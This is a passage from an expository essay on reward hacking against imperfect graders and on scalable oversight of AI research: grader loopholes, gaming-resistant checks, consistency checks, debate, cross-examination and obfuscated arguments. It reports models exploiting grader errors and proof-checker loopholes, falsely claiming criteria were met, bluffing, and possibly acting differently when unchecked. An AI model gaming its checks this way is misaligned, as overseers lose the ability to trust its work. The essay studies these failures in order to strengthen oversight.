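These models were small and the problems easy, so the exact rates may not carry over to research. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw the same decline at Google DeepMind with a more capable model and competition-style problems. The model's accuracy fell while its scores from a weaker judge kept rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical and scientific questions. Scores from a weak grader rose sharply, but scores from a stronger panel rose much less and levelled off.

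People may not do much better than AI judges. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advisers argued for both true and false answers, and reports no evidence that they were more persuasive when the answers were true.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals and built errors into the grader. Random errors slowed training but hardly affected final accuracy. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every wrong answer passed after about 50 training steps, and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like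 text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse even if the false pass rate is very low at first, so measuring that rate before training may give no warning.

Tests for computer programs have learnable errors of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out. Checks of units and limiting cases have the same weakness.

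Detection rates can also fall simply because the author is more capable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites an AI checker whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers got stronger.

### Which checks are hard to game?

The best protection is a check that every wrong answer is very likely to fail, because then the author can't learn a kind of mistake that usually passes. Checks of exact identities can work this way. Suppose an AI system claims that a sum of 300 terms simplifies to a short polynomial in four variables, and that both have degree at most 20. The referee picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 for each variable and calculates both sides exactly. If the claim is wrong, the difference between the two sides is a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere, and by the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* the chance that the two sides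 still match at the random point is at most 1 in 50,000.

That limit holds for every wrong answer, however the author found it, so training can't raise it. With five attempts, the chance of a false pass is at most 1 in 10,000, and the referee can offset this by testing a second random point, which lowers the limit for a single attempt to 1 in 2.5 billion. But the identity also has to determine the answer. The five relations that Guevara and colleagues used to check their gluon formula also hold if every amplitude is zero, so a model trained only on those relations could learn to answer zero.

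It also helps to choose the checks after the author has submitted the answer. Suppose the referee has 20 possible checks and a wrong answer passes 15 of them. If she picks five at random, the answer will pass all five only about 19% of the time. An author who knew the five in advance would only have to prepare for those. *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions a training method that applies this idea by dropping a random part of the grading criteria at every step. Over a long training run, however, the model can still learn to satisfy every criterion on the list.

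The author may also guess what the checker will choose. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people judged a model's programs by writing their own tests. The model had never seen these tests, yet some wrong programs passed all of them. One of these passed only 27% of the more thorough tests that came with the problem. Wen and colleagues suggest the model had learned what kind of tests people write. The critics found that some of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they doubted this explained most of the effect.

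Predictions about data the author hasn't seen are harder to fake. Claude could adjust Schwartz's curves to match a simulation because it had the results, but it could not have done so if Schwartz had run the simulation after receiving the draft. The prediction also has to be precise. An author who only has to say whether a quantity will rise or fall has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

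Smooth plots and statements that the author has verified a result give much less protection, because an author can produce them as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the grading criteria, even when the derivation was missing, and the AI judge could give such answers high scores. The scores fell when the judge had to ignore these claims and quote supporting text for each criterion.

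Adding more judges of the same kind may not help much either. After training, 55% of the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment passed a panel of three models from different developers, all of which had to accept an answer for it to pass. Making a single judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging reduced the false pass rate from 72% to 1%. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. But this requires a judge that can solve the problem, since one that usually can't will also reject most right answers.

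Kenton and colleagues had some success training the same model both to solve problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the solutions were wrong. With the critic, the weaker judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained it on the correct answers. But the critic could fool the judge too. Without a word limit, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every time.

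### When training against a check produces correct work

Training a model against a check can produce correct work if the check rejects fakes and the model can sometimes succeed honestly. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that learned to write Lean proofs. The software that checked its proofs let it add its own commands and definitions, and the model first learned to exploit these loopholes. Its developers then wrote a program to inspect the proofs for such tricks and resumed training from an earlier point. The cheating largely stopped, and the model produced a higher share of valid proofs.

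Honest work also has to earn more reward than bluffing. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) asked models whether short programs contained a bug. A model could either give an input on which the program failed, which a computer can confirm, or say that the program was correct, which tests can't confirm. Suppose a model earns r for a confirmed bug and b for saying that the program is correct, and finds a failing input with probability p when there is a bug. When there is a bug, looking for it earns pr on average and bluffing always earns b, so honesty earns more if pr is greater than b. One of the models tested had p = 0.735, so bluffing earned more when the two rewards were equal. Making r 1.5 times b would raise the average reward for honesty to 1.10b.

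Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with small models on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No model ended up mostly bluffing when pr was greater than b. Slightly below that threshold, a model could still become honest if it got better at the task quickly enough. With pr at 0.95b on one type of logic puzzle, all four models that received r only for valid answers recovered and ended up giving the honest answer 68% to 85% of the time. Four others received r at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all of them ended up bluffing. Setting r too high caused false alarms. With pr at 3b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

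The safest reward in these experiments gave no credit for unproved claims. In the logic puzzles, a model could prove either answer, and models rewarded only for valid proofs stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. By the same reasoning, a developer who rewards an AI system for papers that merely look finished is rewarding it for bluffing whenever the real result is hard to get.

When no proof is available, a stricter judge can reduce false passes, but the model will answer fewer questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), making the judge stricter during training cut one model's wrong answers from 31% to 2% and another's from 18% to 0.4%, but both models refused to answer more often. For research that other people will build on, the reduction in wrong answers is probably worth the extra refusals.

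## Could partial checks guide oversight of research beyond human ability?

Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he could have done the calculation himself. If AI systems produce research that no expert could have done, people will need help to judge it. AI researchers call methods for providing this help *scalable oversight*.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. To judge a string theory textbook, for example, you can try to follow its claims or find out who wrote and reviewed it.

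Most judgments of a claim depend on both its content and the process that produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Most partial checks also depend on the process, since they work less well on an author trained to pass them. Checking the prime factors of a number is a rare exception, because multiplying them together gives either the right product or the wrong one, whoever found them.

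Carlsmith doubts that AI help can extend output-focused evaluation to every subject. He thinks even a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would be poorly placed to evaluate new string theory. He doesn't expect it to help much if the work is divided into many small tasks or the workers can listen to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might be in the same position if AI systems produced superhuman string theory.

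### What could a crowd worker check?

A worker with no training in physics could run some useful checks. Suppose an AI system claims that the quintic threefold contains 242,467,530,000 rational curves of degree 4, and that the coefficient of q⁴ in the physicists' series is 15,517,926,796,875. Each line adds 1 to that coefficient, each conic adds 8, and each curve of degree 4 adds 64. The worker subtracts 2,875 for the lines and 4,874,000 for the conics from the coefficient, divides by 64, and gets exactly the claimed number of degree 4 curves.

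This takes the worker five minutes with a calculator. If the AI had made up the coefficient, the division would leave a remainder 63 times out of 64. But a mathematician has to tell the worker how much each kind of curve adds, and that cubics add nothing to this coefficient.

If the AI supplies the rule as well, the check is worth much less. A dishonest AI could choose a rule that its answer satisfies, and an honest one could base the rule on the same misconception that led to its mistake. It would be safer for experts to write the rules before they see the answer. For example, they could require any theory of quantum gravity to agree with general relativity at low energies, and to give large black holes an entropy of a quarter of their horizon area. A worker could then compare numbers, if the theory came with formulas simple enough to evaluate.

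Such a list covers only settings where physicists already know the answer, but new research is valuable mostly for its claims about other settings. Experts can also put a wrong requirement on the list, as Einstein did with flat space, and a crowd worker would be very unlikely to notice.

### Consistency checks on superhuman models

People can often see that two answers conflict even if they can't tell whether either one is correct, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) bases its checks on this. For instance, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup would contradict itself if it gave the team a lower chance of getting through the group stage.

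Such a check requires questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers don't fit that relation, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues first tried partial checks on chess, which computers play far better than people. The program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Few people could dispute one of its ratings, but a beginner can understand why certain pairs of ratings should match.

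| Change to the position | Why the rating should stay the same | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board with no pawns or castling | Only pawns and castling depend on direction | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | The rating already assumes the best play | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
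| Swap the two sides | Each side faces the same game as before | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that allowed White to checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

A failed consistency check shows that a particular answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that the source is generally unreliable, since Leela fails some checks and still plays at a superhuman level. Failures also become harder to find as the source improves. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, it failed 3 to 6.6 times less often. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures with a program that searched for bad cases as with random testing.

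They also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were current in 2023. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What consistent forecasts must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
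| Monotonicity | Totals never fall over time, and the 100-metre record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both sides of the last equation give the probability that A and B both happen. The failure rates for this check look especially bad partly because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of just over four percentage points therefore counted as strong, while for negation the difference had to exceed 20 points.

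A forecaster can also pass consistency checks without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question about probabilities. Its answers satisfy negation, paraphrasing and Bayes' rule perfectly, just as the relations between gluon amplitudes hold if every amplitude is zero. Training a model to be consistent might therefore teach it only to pass the checks.

Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase is only five more failures and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the forecasts became more consistent overall.

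The third subject Fluri and colleagues tested was bail. Nobody can say for certain whether a bail decision was right, partly because nobody can observe what a jailed suspect would have done if released. But a longer criminal record should not help the suspect. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions of each. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one.

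A crowd worker could test a physics result by asking an AI system to derive the same formula several times, with different units or with the names of two identical particles swapped, and checking whether the answers agree. This would expose careless mistakes, but probably not a misconception that the AI applies consistently.

### Debate and cross-examination

A misconception is easier to find when someone who knows the subject is looking for it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides who is right. People already do something like this. During the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), an audience member said he constantly talks to physicists about quantum gravity without really understanding them, and has learned to get two of them to argue with each other.

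OpenAI tested debate in 2019 with people playing the part of the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, explain that two people who understood a physics puzzle defended different answers, one of them honestly, and a judge tried to identify the correct one. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube already displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

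The team first showed transcripts to Mechanical Turk workers, who tended to finish as fast as possible. They then switched to smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. These puzzles were far easier than string theory, so the result supports Carlsmith's doubt. But the debates had few rules at that stage, and dishonest debaters exploited this by ignoring questions or pretending not to understand them.

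Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter format. Each debater makes a few short claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round is about a single disputed objection. After several rounds, the judge has to decide only a narrow point.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. Suppose one says the bubble makes the ice cube less dense, so the water level must change. If his opponent shows that the ice itself has its normal density, he says he meant the whole cube. If she then shows that the density of the whole cube doesn't matter, he says he meant the ice.

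*Cross-examination* makes it much harder for a debater to switch between meanings of an ambiguous claim. His opponent can question a copy of him from the moment he made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument she attacked later, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. Unless the debater settles on one meaning in advance, his copies may contradict each other, and his opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with an AI system but impossible with a human, so the researchers designed substitutes for human debates, such as having two people on each side.

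The team avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics because they were fairly confident debate would work for those. String theory has plenty of formal mathematics, but a judge would also have to decide whether the mathematics describes the right physics.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps against a debater who knows where the flaw is and hides it. A year later, researchers on the same project found a harder problem, which Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update*. These long arguments for a false conclusion contain a few errors, but neither debater knows where they are.

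They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that mathematicians know is not prime although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater says that it has prime factors other than itself, and proves this with a reliable test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no such prime factor below X.
2. It has none from X upwards.
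3. So it has none at all.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two statements is false, but she can't say which, because knowing that would help her factor the number. She can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why her proof is much easier to check. But they believe a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics puzzle they had been studying. He would repeatedly add supporting statements that sound honest but, if his answer is wrong, are each about as likely to be false as true. His argument would soon depend on false statements that nobody could find without going through all of it.

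Checking a few steps at random does little to help a judge tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is correct too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

This changed their view of how much debate could achieve. In theory, if the debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge could settle questions whose full arguments are far too long for anyone to read. With realistic debaters, the judge can rely only on conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Experts also know many things they can't prove to outsiders. A string theorist might be 90% sure of an answer from long experience, without being able to write down an argument that a crowd worker could check step by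 step.

A protocol from 2025, *prover–estimator debate*, is meant to avoid the problem by not requiring anyone to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then choose one of the probabilities, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that answer by dividing the smaller claim in turn.

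For RSA-2048, the estimator might assign each of the two statements about factors a 50% probability. A prover that can't factor the number doesn't know which estimate to challenge, so the obfuscated argument no longer gives it an advantage.

The protocol works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Long proofs are often unstable because small doubts about each step add up, so the protocol seems better suited to conclusions supported by several separate lines of evidence. It also assumes that the people who judge the smallest claims, or the AI systems that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

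### When AI checkers make the same mistake

Debate also depends on the debaters disagreeing when one of them is wrong. If both are copies of the same model, they may share a mistake, and then neither will point it out.

Using models from different companies helps, but the results from Schwartz and Zhou show that even these models can be wrong together, perhaps because companies train them in similar ways. The people who review the models' work also share biases.

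The problem gets worse when people have to combine many results into one judgment. Suppose ten papers written by AI systems each conclude that a new AI model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong, so they could provide little more evidence than one.

In this example, a careful reader could notice the shared theory. Other connections are much harder to see, and comparing the checkers two at a time can miss them completely. Suppose three AI checkers face four equally likely situations. In one, all three are wrong, and in each of the others, only one is wrong, with a different checker wrong each time. Each checker is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as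 they would be if their errors were independent.

Dividing the question into smaller ones for a debate doesn't solve this, because someone still has to combine the answers. Reading fewer papers would leave fewer connections to examine, but if an AI system chooses which papers people read, their judgment depends on that choice.

### Is evaluating research easier than doing it?

Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when he gave his 2023 talk, is more optimistic. He hopes that AI systems can do much of *alignment research*, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. He argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. People can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one. He accepts exceptions such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than unscrambling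 it without the key, but he thinks the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

Leike's main example is a large computer program. Nobody can reliably find every bug in it, but if an AI assistant points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, a person can easily confirm the bug. He imagines extending this in levels, where people use assistants they can check to evaluate harder work, then use AI systems trained on that work as assistants for even harder work. He acknowledges that it is difficult to know when to trust the assistants at higher levels.

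NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Almost all computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and they often cite this belief to support the principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but it doesn't show how hard it is to check solutions to problems outside NP. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

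A referee doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can demand a proof that the program stops, or send it back and ask for a simpler program. This works well when the author has many acceptable solutions to choose from, but less well for research, because a correct result may have no simple explanation. Sending work back also gives the author another attempt, so if her check is weak, a wrong result is more likely to pass.

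Computer security shows both sides of the dispute. Verifying that a program has no vulnerabilities is very hard, but confirming a particular one is usually easy, by exploiting it. Similarly, a scientist can often confirm an AI system's claim that a paper has overlooked something. But if the AI says that the paper has overlooked nothing, she has no specific finding to check and can only judge the claim by how often this AI finds a problem when there is one.

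Leike proposes planting flaws in answers to test whether AI help makes people better at evaluating them. Each evaluator sees either the original answer or a version with an added flaw, chosen at random, and some evaluators get help from an AI system. In an earlier experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model. An audience member objected that evaluators might detect an alteration without understanding what was wrong with the text. Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

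### Where exact checks run out

Both sides of this dispute can be right, but about different fields. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: research that people judge by a single number, such as a test score; "normal science", which includes mathematics; and *conceptual research*. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy and long-range forecasting, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

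| Research | What a non-expert could check | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Whether several proof checkers accept the code | Whether the formal statement means what the author claims |
| Theoretical physics | Numbers in known limits, and agreement between separate calculations | Which limits and identities apply |
| Experimental science | Whether a prediction came true or a result repeats | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
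| Philosophy and long-range forecasting | Whether some of the answers contradict each other | Almost everything else |

Even experimental science contains conceptual errors that exact checks miss. Suppose one method finds that nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal in one millisecond, another finds that they take ten, and both results repeat perfectly. The faster method may instead be measuring how quickly the chemical drifts away. Under Carlsmith's definition, this suggestion is not conceptual research, because scientists could test it. But someone has to think of it first, and no test can show that scientists have considered every such explanation.

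String theory is an awkward case because outsiders can check much of its mathematics but almost none of its claims about nature. Carlsmith says that debates in theoretical physics are harder to resolve when they don't lead to testable predictions.

Some alignment research has the same problem, and mistakes in it could do much more harm. If an AI system makes a mistake while designing a better model, its developers can usually try again. Carlsmith points out that they might not get a second chance if the mistake is in the argument that a powerful model is safe. Nobody can test that argument directly, because the test would give a possibly dangerous model the opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

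He is more hopeful about alignment research that people can test by experiment, and suggests using AI systems to do much of it, including experiments on oversight. One of his proposals would directly test his doubt about string theory. Researchers would keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, and physicists who don't know the field well would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. Because string theorists already know the answers, the experiment would show how often each method of oversight leads outsiders to the right one. Researchers could run a similar test in philosophy by planting subtle mistakes in arguments.

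Such experiments can't go beyond what human experts already know. For problems beyond that limit, Carlsmith suggests training an AI system on easy physics problems and testing it on somewhat harder ones that people can still judge. Good results would be some evidence that the system will also do well on problems people can't judge. But a model could pass all of these tests and still deliberately behave differently when it detected that people couldn't check its answers.
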